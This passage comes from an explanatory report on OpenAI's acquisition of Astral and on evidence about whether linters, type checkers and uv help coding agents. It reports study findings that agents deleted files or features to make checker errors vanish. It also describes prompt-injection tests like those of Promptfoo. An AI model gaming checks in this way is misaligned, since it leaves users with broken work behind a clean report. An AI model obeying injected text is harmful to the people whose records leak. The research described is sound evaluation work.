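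Astral's *Benchmarks* (2024), published around the time of uv's release, describes the test conditions more carefully. Astral ran the tests on macOS, with Python 3.12.0 for the other tools, and used the packages needed to build the documentation of Trio, a Python library. It warned that results could vary dramatically with the operating system, the file system and the packages. If one package takes a long time to build from source, every tool must wait for it. Astral also called the comparison with Poetry unfair, because Poetry was producing a lockfile for several platforms and uv did not yet do so. uv now produces such a lockfile too, so the early figures do not show how the two tools compare today.

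On a slow connection, download speed can affect installation time more than the choice of installer. A 500 MB package takes 40 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second with any installer. uv downloads many packages at once, which helps when there are lots of small ones. It saves the most time for people who repeatedly install the same packages on one machine.

### How much comes from Rust

Rust accounts for less of uv's speed than Astral's advertising suggests. Nesbitt points out that requesting part of a wheel, downloading packages in parallel and linking files from a shared cache would all work in Python. pip could also adopt PubGrub. Willison (2025), in *26th December 2025*, agreed that the speed came from more than a rewrite in Rust, though he was commenting on Nesbitt's article and had not tested uv separately. Marsh made a similar point, noting that uv kept getting faster even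 though it had been in Rust from the start.

uv also gains speed by doing less than pip. It ignores pip's configuration files and an obsolete package format that pip still accepts. If a package says it works only with Python versions below 4, uv disregards the limit, because most authors add it as a precaution and it would force the solver to try many more combinations. When a company uses its own package index alongside PyPI, uv stops at the first index that has the package. That saves requests and also protects against attackers who upload a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a private one.

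When pip installs a package, it also translates it into bytecode, the form that Python runs. uv skips this step by default, which makes installation faster but postpones part of the work, because Python then translates the package when a program first loads it. The first run therefore takes longer, and a benchmark that times only the installation leaves out that extra time.

Rust makes the clearest difference when everything is already in the cache and most of the remaining work is calculation. uv has no interpreter to start up, and it can spread work over several processor cores more easily than a Python program can. Rust also gives programmers close control over memory, which Astral used to speed up the comparison of version numbers. A solver compares versions constantly, and Python's rules allow complicated version numbers with pre-releases and local labels, but more than 90% are simple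 enough to fit into one 64-bit number. uv gives each part of the version a fixed place in that number, with the most important part first, so it can tell which of two versions is newer with a single comparison. For example, 1.10.0 becomes a larger number than 1.9.2 because 10 is larger than 9.

Marsh said that this change made one difficult test three to four times faster when the cache was full. He credited it to BurntSushi, the engineer who Willison thought might alone be worth the purchase price. It illustrates the skill OpenAI may have wanted, although Marsh added that programmers could do the same in other languages.

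Nobody appears to have measured how much of uv's overall speed advantage comes from Rust. That would require a Python version of uv with the same design, which doesn't exist. Nesbitt believes that the standards and the dropped features matter more, and he corrected his article after a reader pointed out that it overstated how much some techniques depended on Rust. His view fits the timings above, since uv's advantage is greatest where it can reuse earlier work. If he is right, OpenAI probably didn't buy Astral for a secret technique, since most of the ideas would also work in other companies' tools.

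pip has already adopted one of them. Since 2023 it has also been able to read a package's requirements from PyPI without downloading the whole wheel, so it no longer suffers from all the delays that Nesbitt describes. A speed ratio therefore applies only to the versions of pip and uv that somebody tested. Nesbitt expects pip to stay behind all the same, because its maintainers have to keep 15 years of unusual cases working.

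ty faces a different kind of competition. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has written its own type checker, Pyrefly, which is also in Rust, so the choice of language gives ty no advantage over it. The two also do different amounts of work. Pyrefly tries to work out what an undeclared function returns, which takes time but can expose mistakes that a more lenient checker lets through. A fair comparison would have to count the real errors and false alarms from each tool as well as the milliseconds.

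## Experiments on whether such tools help coding agents

No published experiment appears to compare Codex's performance with and without Astral's tools. The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from other models and other code-checking tools.

### One small repair, step by step

Suppose the rain gauge writes `nan`, short for "not a number", on days when it fails. A single `nan` makes the month's average `nan`, so the owner asks an agent to leave those days out. One of the project's tests checks that the average of the readings 2, `nan` and 4 is 3.

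The agent runs `uv sync`, which creates the virtual environment and installs the versions in the lockfile. It then rewrites the function:

```python
def average(readings: list[float]) -> float:
    valid = [r for r in readings if not math.isnan(r)]
    if not valid:
        return "no data"
    return sum(valid) / len(readings)
```

This version has three mistakes, which come to light one at a time:

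| Step | Command | What comes back | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | `uv sync` | No error. A package that doesn't exist, or versions that conflict, would stop it here | Goes on to edit |
| Lint | `ruff check` | The name `math` is undefined | Adds `import math` |
| Check types | `ty check` | The function promises a number but can return text | Returns `math.nan` when there are no readings |
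| Test | `uv run pytest` | Expected 3, got 2 | Divides by `len(valid)` |
| Repeat | All three checks | No errors | Stops |

The test would also have exposed the missing import, because Python stops with an error when it reaches an unknown name. It would have missed the `"no data"` mistake, since no test covers a month without readings. Neither Ruff nor ty could have found the wrong division, because it is valid code that gives the wrong answer.

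### How much time faster checks save

Suppose a bigger job takes 20 of these rounds. If linting and type checking take 30 seconds a round, the agent spends 10 minutes waiting for them. At 1 second a round, it waits 20 seconds. If each round also includes 20 seconds for the model and a minute for the tests, making the checks 30 times faster cuts the whole job from almost 37 minutes to 27, or by about a quarter.

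Measurements of real agents suggest that the saving is often smaller. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, timed Claude Code on 144 programming tasks with two small models. The models' work took 40–45% of the time. Starting the agent and its container, an isolated environment for running software, took another 31–48%, and commands and other tools took only 13–24%. Running tests took the largest share of the command time, and installing packages took about a tenth. Package installation therefore took roughly 1–2% of a task's time, or about 5 to 12 seconds of a typical eight minutes.

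uv could not have saved much there, but each task came with a large prebuilt container image made for that project. An agent that starts on an empty machine has far more to install.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of the total but 85% of the tool time. Cutting a linter's run from three seconds to a fraction of a second therefore makes little difference to most jobs. Speeding up a type checker that takes several minutes on a very large codebase, such as OpenAI's, would make more difference.

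### What feedback from checkers does

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested whether the checks lead to better code. Three recent Claude models tried to repair 31 defects planted in 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) across five programming languages. They did this with and without findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker whose maker employs Wynter. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the feature the pull request was meant to add.

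| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Sonnet repaired twice as many with the findings as Fable did without them, at about a fifth of the cost, which suggests that external feedback can help more than a bigger model.

These results do not show that Ruff would have the same effect. With its default settings, Ruff found none of the seven Python defects, and nine free tools together found 8 of the 31 defects. Most of the defects broke project-specific rules, such as which part of the program may use which other part. CodeAssure had those rules, but the free tools did not. When a defect was visible in the code itself, the unaided models repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. That result covers only three pull requests, but it suggests that current models already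 handle many of the mistakes a general-purpose linter looks for.

Wynter did not test ty, but one of the Python defects was of a kind that type checkers catch. A function had gained a required input, and four places in the program still called it without one. Pylint, an older Python linter, found all four, while CodeAssure reported only one. An incomplete list of errors like this can make a weak agent's work worse. Haiku fixed the defect in all five runs when working alone, but with CodeAssure's report, it fixed only the reported call in four of the five runs and then stopped. The two larger models fixed everything with or without the report.

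An agent can also make an error message disappear without solving the problem. Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, usually by deleting the file that contained the defect. CodeAssure's warnings about deleted files cut this to zero, but some agents then removed the offending behaviour from a Python file and left the file in place. *LintEval* (2026) found a similar problem when models revised code in response to a linter. Repeated feedback removed more alerts but did not resolve the trade-off between removing alerts and keeping the program working, so ordinary tests are still necessary however good the linter is.

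A checker may also help when it finds no problems. Wynter gave the models five pull requests with nothing wrong in them. When asked to review these and fix any problems, the unaided models changed the code in 64% to 100% of runs. When CodeAssure reported nothing to fix, the models never changed the code. The instructions also differed, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study, provides a little evidence on type checking from everyday work. It compared an agent's work in Python and in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. With Claude Opus, 48% of the Python commits (saved changes) were fixes, compared with 42% of the TypeScript ones. With a model running on the company's own machines, the figures were 87% and 63%. These results fit the idea that a type checker catches mistakes before the agent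 saves them, and that weaker models benefit more from it. But the project used the two languages for different parts, and neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

### Applying type rules while the model writes

A checker normally runs on finished code, but researchers have also tried applying the rules while a model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and a constraint program can reject any token that would make a type error unavoidable, so that the model has to choose another.

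Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built this method for part of TypeScript and tested it on six open models. Type errors accounted for 94% of the compilation errors in the models' unconstrained code. The method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote new code or translated it from another language. The share of programs that worked rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, because code can satisfy every type rule and still do the wrong thing.

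Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reran the method on the same six models and got the opposite result on whether the code worked. Across about 100,000 generated programs, the unconstrained models did better in nearly every comparison. Qwen 2.5, the strongest of the six, solved 82% of one set of problems without the constraints and 72% with them.

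The researchers traced the loss to gaps in the constraint program, which did not support all of TypeScript. For example, it rejected calls to functions that the model had not yet defined, even though TypeScript allows them to be defined further down. The model then had to continue with text to which it had assigned a low probability, and it often rambled until it ran out of time or tokens. Constraints did help when the rules were complete, as they were for syntax but not for types. The gain was up to 54% for a very small model but only 2.5% for one with 32 billion parameters.

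All six models from the original experiment are well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about today's agents. The lesson about incomplete rules probably still applies, and Python would be a hard case because so much Python code declares no types. ty could not do the job in its present form. Mündler and colleagues explain that an ordinary type checker checks finished programs, whereas this method has to determine whether an unfinished one can still be completed correctly. Astral's engineers might be able to build such a tool, but OpenAI would have reason to want it only if it helped large models much more than these results suggest.

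### Finding code with a language server

Kennedy's idea that Astral's tools might help Codex understand code is plausible. An agent can use ty as a language server to find where a program defines and uses a function, while the usual text search also finds the same word in comments and unrelated places.

*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared language servers with text search in a small study of three Claude models. The study used older Python language servers, not ty. When the task was to find the file that needed changing, the language server increased token use by 6% for Opus 4.8 and 118% for Sonnet 4.6. It reduced token use only for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by about 26%. When the models could choose either method, they almost always searched the text.

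The language server was more useful for listing every place that calls a function. With it, Opus listed no false matches, but with text search, about a quarter of the places it listed were wrong. With either method, the agent missed about a third of the real calls because it stopped looking too soon. The benefit was largest for functions with common names, such as `stream`, and disappeared for those with distinctive names. For this task, the models chose the language server about half the time without prompting.

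Text search solved every task that involved renaming something across several files. The best version of the language server did almost as well, but fell short because a rename also has to change comments and other text that the server ignores.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reported a more favourable result. Two other models, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, solved more real software issues when they had tools based on pyright, Microsoft's free type checker for Python. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, they make it unlikely that a language server helps every agent, and Xu's results suggest that the strongest models often do without one.

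### Setting up a repository

uv's main job comes before any of this. An agent that has just downloaded somebody else's project, or repository, needs the right version of Python and the right packages before it can run a single test.

*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) points out that many well-known coding benchmarks give the agent an environment that people have already configured by hand. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence of how well agents install software, or of how much uv helps.

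*EnvBench* (2025) tests repository set-up directly, on 994 repositories in Python, Java and Kotlin. It leaves out any repository that a simple script can configure, which would tend to exclude projects that one uv command can install. An earlier agent set up 21 of 40 Python repositories in 2024, but that result is weak evidence about today's agents. Later benchmarks are stricter. *SetupX* (2026) uses 100 of EnvBench's Python repositories, all of which have their own tests, and rates 19 of them as highly difficult. *DeployBench* (2026) counts a set-up as successful only if the agent can then run a chosen experiment from a research paper.

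*DeployBench* still describes set-up as a bottleneck, caused partly by system libraries, graphics drivers and package versions that have changed over time. uv handles package versions well when a project has a lockfile, but old research projects often have none, so the agent must work out which versions were used. uv does not install graphics drivers. A fast installer should help by letting an agent try more combinations in the same time, but nobody appears to have measured how many more repositories an agent can set up with uv than with pip.

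Other teams have already built uv into their agents. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that rebuilds old versions of projects so that researchers can turn past bugs into test problems. The agent sets uv to ignore package versions released after the bug report, because a newer version might hide the bug or break the project. The researchers did this a year before OpenAI announced the deal, and they did not need permission to use uv.

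*BootstrapAgent* (2026) saves what an agent learned while setting up a repository so that the next agent can reuse it. For several languages other than Python, including Java and Rust, it instructs the agent to prefer the package manager indicated by the project's lockfile. A similar rule for Python would lead any company's agent to prefer uv in projects with a uv lockfile.

### Package names that models invent

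Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of those names on PyPI, anyone who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code, a trick known as slopsquatting.

The standard measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist is *We Have a Package for You!* by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five newer models with the same prompts and checked the names against the live registries in November 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, but the best new model did no better than the best old one.

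Every model invented a larger share of package names for Python than for JavaScript. Of the Python packages that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini mentioned, 6% did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. People registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malicious software before the registries removed it.

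These models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and several are cheaper versions, so the rates may be lower for the strongest models of late 2026. The test also allowed each model only one response, whereas an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error, from pip as well as uv, and can look for the right name.

Neither installer raises an error if somebody has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. One was `pil`, although the popular imaging package is called Pillow. Their detector therefore also judges a package by its name and its record on PyPI. An installer could do the same, and uv's date limit would already hide a malicious package published after the chosen date.

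Another solution, *PackMonitor* (2026), blocks invented package names as the model writes them. This requires control of the model and a list of real packages. OpenAI could have done this without buying an installer, because it controls its own models and PyPI's list is public.

### Using the tools and owning them

The evidence so far is about agents using tools, and any agent can run Astral's tools, which are free. Suppose ty helped Codex complete five more tasks in every hundred. Claude Code could run ty too, and if it gained the same five, OpenAI would have a better product but no advantage over Anthropic. Such gains would justify the purchase only if owning the tools gave Codex something that a free download does not.

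On Talk Python, Marsh described the chance to design the models, the harness and the tools together as a possible advantage. He presented it as something to explore and, after a month at OpenAI, had no results to report. Willison had doubted that building the tools into an agent would help much more than telling the agent when to run them.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing Willison's doubt. It compared 17 ways of getting agents to check their work, using seven Chinese models. The agents followed only 6% to 14% of their edits with a recognisable check before editing again or finishing. The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (real software issues).

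| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to check the work | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Automatic reminder after each edit | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| The same reminder, worded as a message from the user | +5.4 | −0.3 |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Telling the agent once at the start to check its work was about as effective as having the harness remind it after each edit, which supports Willison's view. Having a second model review the work was more effective than either, and added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. But the harness only reminded the agent to check its work and did not run a linter itself. An agent can ignore a reminder or choose a poor test.

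In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did build the checks into their harness. After an agent edits a Python file, the harness runs Ruff or a simpler checker and includes any errors in its reply to the agent. They left this on while testing other features, so they did not measure its effect separately. In one comparison, they removed it along with all the special tools for reading and editing files, leaving the agent with only a command line. Models that were good at using the command line still worked well and cost much less, while weaker ones did worse. This result is again mildly favourable to Willison, though too many things changed at once to isolate Ruff's effect. The researchers, who work at Zoom and three universities, could use Ruff in their harness without owning Astral.

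Marsh's idea has some indirect support. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested how the wording of an error message affects a model's next attempt. A message that gave the error's location, what the model had written and the allowed alternatives worked much better than a raw error message. Giving the location without the alternatives was not enough. The experiment used a text adventure game, so the effect on Python code could be smaller. ty's messages already contain much of this information, and any harness can reword them.

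The other part of Marsh's idea is to train the model to use the tools. *SWE-Master* describes one such attempt, in which researchers trained their own model further with the pyright-based tools. They don't own pyright, but this kind of training only requires access to the model and for the tool to be available.

An experiment could separate the two views by giving the same model the same tasks in four different set-ups:

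- Ruff and ty are installed, but nobody mentions them to the agent.
- The agent's instructions tell it to run both after every edit.
- The harness runs both after every edit and shows the agent the results.
- OpenAI has also changed the tools' output and trained the model on it.

If automatic checks clearly beat the written instructions, Willison was wrong. If the jointly designed version clearly beat automatic checks with the public tools, Marsh was right that joint design helps. The researchers would have to judge the results with tests that the agent cannot see, and count deleted features as failures. They would also need large codebases with few declared types, because the problems that OpenAI wants ty to solve would not show up in small, tidy projects.

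Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though OpenAI may have run it internally. Even if the jointly designed version clearly won, the value of ownership would remain uncertain, because Anthropic or Google could do the same with the public code. Showing that OpenAI needed to own Astral would require one of them to try that and do worse.

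## What OpenAI has built and bought for Codex since the deal

By early December 2026, seven months after Astral's team joined the Codex group, OpenAI did not appear to have documented any deep integration of Astral's tools into Codex. Codex's cloud machines come with uv and Ruff, as they did before the deal. Otherwise, Codex runs the tools as any other agent would, usually because a project already uses them or its owner has asked for them.

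In 2026 OpenAI also agreed to buy three other companies that make tools for software developers, Promptfoo, Ona and Pierre, and hired the founders of a fourth, Git AI.

### What comes with Codex

OpenAI runs each Codex cloud task in a container that starts from a standard image, a ready-made collection of installed software, and publishes a reference version of that image. The reference version included uv and Ruff by January 2026, two months before the Astral announcement, according to SourcePulse's *codex-universal by openai*. *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026), a guide from 31 May, also lists both, about a month after Astral's team had arrived. Neither list includes ty, although both include its competitors mypy and pyright, along with Poetry and Black, a formatter that competes with Ruff. The image Codex runs is not identical to the reference version, so it may include ty. OpenAI evidently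 chose uv and Ruff before it owned them, and it did not drop their competitors straight afterwards.

In April, OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, part of the Codex documentation, named three Python package managers whose projects Codex could set up automatically: pip, Pipenv and Poetry. uv was missing, and the guide from 31 May still gave the same three. The owner of a project that used uv could write a setup script instead. For the rainfall chart, it might be:

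```bash
uv sync
uv tool install ty
```

The second line adds ty. OpenAI's own sample script used pip to install pyright and Poetry to install the project's other Python packages.

Once the setup was finished, Codex had only the command line to work with. It would try to run any checks that the owner listed in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, such as:

```text
After changing Python code, run `ruff check` and `ty check`.
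Fix any errors before you finish.
```

Without such instructions, the model must choose which checks to run. OpenAI told users that access to linters and formatters often improves the agent's performance, but it gave no figures.

The cloud service also reduced the benefit of a fast installer by saving each prepared container for up to 12 hours, so that later tasks could skip the setup. If pip takes 60 seconds to install a project's packages, uv takes 10, and a team runs 20 tasks from one saved container, uv saves 50 seconds, or 2.5 seconds a task. It would save more if the team had Codex update the packages whenever it reopened the container, which the service allowed.

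OpenAI introduced a new version of Codex Cloud at the end of September. According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), Codex now inspects a project, works out which versions and tools the project needs, then prepares and tests the setup. The owner reviews the result and publishes it as an environment, and every later task starts from a fresh copy. Codex would have a reason to choose uv if the project had a uv lockfile, as would any other agent.

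In June, most Codex work still ran on people's own computers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is making Codex more useful in Chrome and the cloud*. On a personal computer, the agent depends on what the owner has installed. In Real Python's *Run uv*, a lesson from a course on Codex, for example, learners have to install uv themselves before they start.

The clearest integration of Astral's tools with a coding agent is in Anthropic's Claude Code. Astral publishes an official plugin for it, which the Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes in *How to install the Astral plugins for Claude Code*. The plugin contains skills, which are written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. The Ruff skill, for example, covers linting, formatting and moving a project from older tools. The plugin also connects Claude Code to ty's language server. In the accompanying notes, *claude code plugins*,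 Astral recommended adding a standing instruction to use the skills, because Claude sometimes needed prompting.

Astral had released this plugin by March 2026, while it was still independent, and does not seem to have made one for Codex. A Codex version would be mostly the same instructions in a different format. Its absence suggests that OpenAI either saw little benefit in it or had another plan, such as training its models to use the tools without instructions.

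If OpenAI bought Astral mainly for its tools, Codex should eventually run them without being told to, but there is no public sign yet that it does. This is only weak evidence against that motive, because OpenAI set no date for deeper integrations, and its documentation would not show whether it had trained a model on ty's error messages. In October, Astral linked two of its own tools through an experimental `uv check` command, but Sklenka (2026) presented it in *Bringing uv and ty together* as an improvement for Python programmers in general.

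### Purchases at other stages of software work

In March, OpenAI wrote that it wanted Codex to take part in "the entire development workflow". The table shows where each purchase or hire fits.

| Stage | Company | What it makes | What OpenAI wanted it for | What users were promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI applications | Promptfoo, announced 9 March | Tests that look for security weaknesses in AI applications | Security testing in Frontier, OpenAI's platform for "AI coworkers" | The team would keep supporting its open-source project |
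| Installing packages and checking code | Astral, announced 19 March | uv, Ruff and ty | Letting Codex work more directly with tools that programmers already use | Continued support for the open-source tools |
| Running long tasks | Ona, announced 11 June, closed 10 August | Secure cloud environments for agents | Letting Codex work for hours or days inside a customer's own cloud | No specific promise about existing services or open-source work in OpenAI's announcement |
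| Measuring results | Founders of Git AI, hired by September | A record of which agent, model and prompt produced each line of code | Giving companies data on how agents perform and what they get for the cost | Nothing reported |
| Storing and reviewing code | Pierre, announced 4 November | Code Storage, a paid service, and open-source parts for code-review screens | Adapting the way teams manage code to work with agents | The projects stay open source, and customers can keep using Code Storage after closing |

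Promptfoo fits this list least well because OpenAI (2026) planned to build its technology into Frontier, where companies create and manage agents for their staff, and not into Codex. Promptfoo's software tests AI applications before release by attacking them. One test might use hidden text in a web page to tell a customer-service agent to reveal private records, a trick known as prompt injection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) also mentions data leaks and unsafe use of tools among the risks Promptfoo covers.

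OpenAI had already built its own security tool for ordinary software. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* reported that OpenAI introduced Codex Security, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in a project and proposes fixes, three days before the Promptfoo announcement. Codex can now also review pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub for security problems, as well as doing ordinary code reviews, according to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*.

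OpenAI made Promptfoo's users much the same promise it made Astral's users ten days later. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security*, the Promptfoo team would continue to support the open-source project but would also develop features for large companies within Frontier. Both teams would have to divide their time between their free projects and OpenAI's products.

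### Long tasks and their cost

Ona's environments run inside the customer's own cloud and keep going after the engineer has left. An agent modernising a bank's old payment system might need two days, and if it runs on an engineer's laptop, it stops when the engineer closes the lid. The bank may also refuse to let its code and passwords leave its own systems. Under the plan OpenAI announced in June, it would provide the model and coordinate the work, while the customer would control what the agent could access and keep a log of what it did.

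Landgraf wrote in *Ona is joining OpenAI* that he had not been thinking about a sale three months earlier. Ona's customers included the oldest bank in the United States and one of Europe's largest drug companies, and their weekly use of its agents had grown thirteenfold since the start of the year. Landgraf thought that such companies seem slow because their mistakes can have serious consequences. OpenAI wrote that these companies needed more than capable models.

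Seven weeks after the Ona deal closed, OpenAI launched the new Codex Cloud. VeitB (2026) told users in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, that they could close their laptops and their agents would keep working. This is very close to what OpenAI had said it wanted Ona for. But the post did not mention Ona, and OpenAI may have built most of the new Codex Cloud before the deal closed, since seven weeks is a short time to combine two systems. No comparable Python feature had appeared by then, although Astral's team had been at OpenAI for almost five months.

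Git AI's software helps companies find out whether an agent is worth its cost. It extends Git, the open-source tool that most programmers use to record versions of their code, by labeling each line with the agent, model and prompt that produced it. The label stays when programmers combine or rearrange changes, so a manager could see how much of each agent's code was later replaced. For example, two agents might each write 10,000 lines in a month, but programmers might later replace 4,000 of the first agent's lines and only 500 of the second's, a difference that counting the lines written would miss.

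Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarises a report from The New Stack, says the founders joined Codex to build such measurements for large companies. Their tool also works with Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, so a company can use it to compare Codex with its competitors. OpenAI appears to have hired the founders without buying a whole company. It could have tried to recruit a few of Astral's engineers the same way, but that would not have given it control of uv, Ruff and ty. Its decision to buy Astral instead slightly strengthens the case that it wanted more than the staff.

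### Pierre and OpenAI's own code

The load that agents put on OpenAI's own systems helps explain why it bought Pierre. Programmers using Git work on separate branches of a project and push, or send, their changes to a shared server. An engineer working alone might push one branch at a time, but with ten Codex agents the same engineer may have ten branches under way, and each push can set off automated tests that download the code again. OpenAI keeps its code in one very large repository, so all this traffic went to the same place.

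OpenAI's answer was Pando, a new system for its Git servers. Programmers and agents still use the ordinary Git commands. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, explains that Pando makes two main changes behind them:

- Pando records updates to each branch separately, so pushes get in each other's way only if they change the same branch.
- Pando stores the bundle of data that arrives with a push and reuses it for other people's downloads, so it does not have to prepare a new bundle for each person.

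As a result, the typical push takes nearly 80% less time, but someone who reads several branches at once may see them as they stood at slightly different moments. Pando sends out almost a petabyte (about a million gigabytes) of data a day.

OpenAI (2026) described Pando in *Scaling Git at OpenAI* on 2 November, two days before it announced the Pierre deal. In that announcement, OpenAI connected the two, writing that its own work had shown how "the systems around Git need to evolve". Pando is for OpenAI's internal use, while Pierre already sells a storage service for code that agents write. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* that one customer, the AI company Lovable, used the service to cut the delay in retrieving code by about 70%. OpenAI plans to bring the service's features into Codex. Deutscher noted that some observers saw the purchase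 as a challenge to Microsoft's GitHub.

Pierre also makes Trees and Diffs, two open-source components already in the Codex app. Trees helps people navigate a project's files, and Diffs marks the lines that have changed. If Codex converted the rainfall readings into numbers, Diffs would show the old line next to the new one for the owner to check. OpenAI had therefore twice chosen to buy the maker of free software it already used in Codex. With Pierre, it also stands to get a paid service that it wants to keep, whereas Astral's team decided to wind down pyx.

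Pando also shows that OpenAI could build demanding tools in Rust without Astral's help. One engineer designed it, a team of Codex agents wrote it, and it was in use after ten weeks, according to *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's account. It began handling real work in April, before Astral's team arrived. But Pando has to suit only one company, which can tell its engineers to use it. A new competitor to uv would have had to handle millions of other people's projects and persuade their owners to switch. OpenAI therefore more likely bought Astral for its existing users and its experience with their unusual cases than because it lacked people who could write such software.

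### How far the purchases support the plan

These deals make OpenAI's claim that Codex should cover all of software development look more credible, because a company that wanted only a better code-writing model would have had little use for Ona's cloud environments or Pierre's storage. Newsroom America reported that, with Pierre, OpenAI wants to cover everything "from the first branch an agent creates" to the release of the finished software. In May, OpenAI (2026) said companies were already using Codex for work ranging from code review to dealing with faults in running systems.

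The purchases do not cover every stage of software development, however, as none of the five companies specialises in planning software or releasing it to users. Codex may handle some of this without an acquisition, just as OpenAI developed its own security agent. Not all of OpenAI's purchases suited Codex. It also bought Torch, a health-care technology company, for about $60 million, according to Quartz (2026). The developer-tool purchases can therefore look like a neater sequence when they are separated from OpenAI's other deals.

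Another explanation is that OpenAI simply bought small teams of good engineers wherever it found them. Deutscher reported that Pierre's team would eventually help OpenAI "ship new products and platforms", which could include work well beyond code storage. This explanation and the broader plan for Codex can both be true, and the list of purchases is not enough to tell whether one or both applied.

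It also shows little about how much Astral's tools matter to the plan, since Ona and Pierre would have served the same purposes even if OpenAI had not bought Astral. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo, Astral or Pierre, so their prices can't help show which deals it valued most.

### Codex for people who do not program

Codex has also spread beyond programmers. In June, OpenAI said that knowledge workers, such as analysts and marketers, made up about 20% of Codex's users and were growing more than three times as fast as developers, according to Latent Space's *Codex from 0 to 10M Users*. OpenAI has added plugins for sales, investment banking and share investing. A hypothetical example shows how quickly programmers could lose their majority. If the number of developers grew by 10% a month and the number of other users by 30%, the second group's share would rise from 20% to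 about 40% in six months.

ChatGPT Work uses the same harness as Codex, but some of its tasks have no obvious use for a Python type checker. Akshay Nathan, who leads core product engineering at OpenAI, told Latent Space about someone who had a photograph of a missing parcel at the wrong address. The agent compared the photograph with property listings in the neighbourhood and identified the apartment building.

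Python may still matter even when users don't see it. Nathan described asking both Codex and ChatGPT Work for a retirement calculator as a spreadsheet. Codex shows the changes to the underlying files, while ChatGPT Work hides them. An agent could write a Python program to make the spreadsheet and use uv to install what the program needs, and the user might never know. OpenAI's *Agents API* also offers the Codex harness to outside developers, so faster package installation could help other companies' agents too. ty is less useful in such cases, because a program that makes one spreadsheet is usually short, may declare no types, and is often not needed again.

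## Competition with Anthropic and the fear of unequal treatment

Codex's main competitor is Anthropic's Claude Code. On the day of the Astral announcement, Willison called the competition "fierce" and worried about one "bad version of this deal", in which OpenAI might use its ownership of uv as leverage against Anthropic. He gave no example. Anthropic had bought Bun, another popular free programming tool, three months earlier, so there is now a year of evidence about how an AI company treats such a tool after buying it.

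### Users and revenue

The public figures for Codex are mostly numbers of users, while those for Claude Code are mostly amounts of money.

| Date | Codex, weekly users | Claude Code, annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | – | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Under 1 million | About $2.5 billion |
| March 2026 | Over 2 million | Over $6 billion by the end of the month |
| April 2026 | – | Over $10 billion by the end of the month |
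| June 2026 | Over 5 million | Over $14 billion |
| July 2026 | About 10 million, including ChatGPT Work | About $14.4 billion (outside estimate) |
| August 2026 | About 20 million, probably including ChatGPT Work | About $15.1 billion (outside estimate) |

Anthropic itself announced the $1 billion figure. The later revenue figures come from a Chinese article, 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* ("Has Codex Begun to Turn the Tables on Claude Code?", 2026). The article's July and August figures are estimates by TickerTrends, a data-tracking service.

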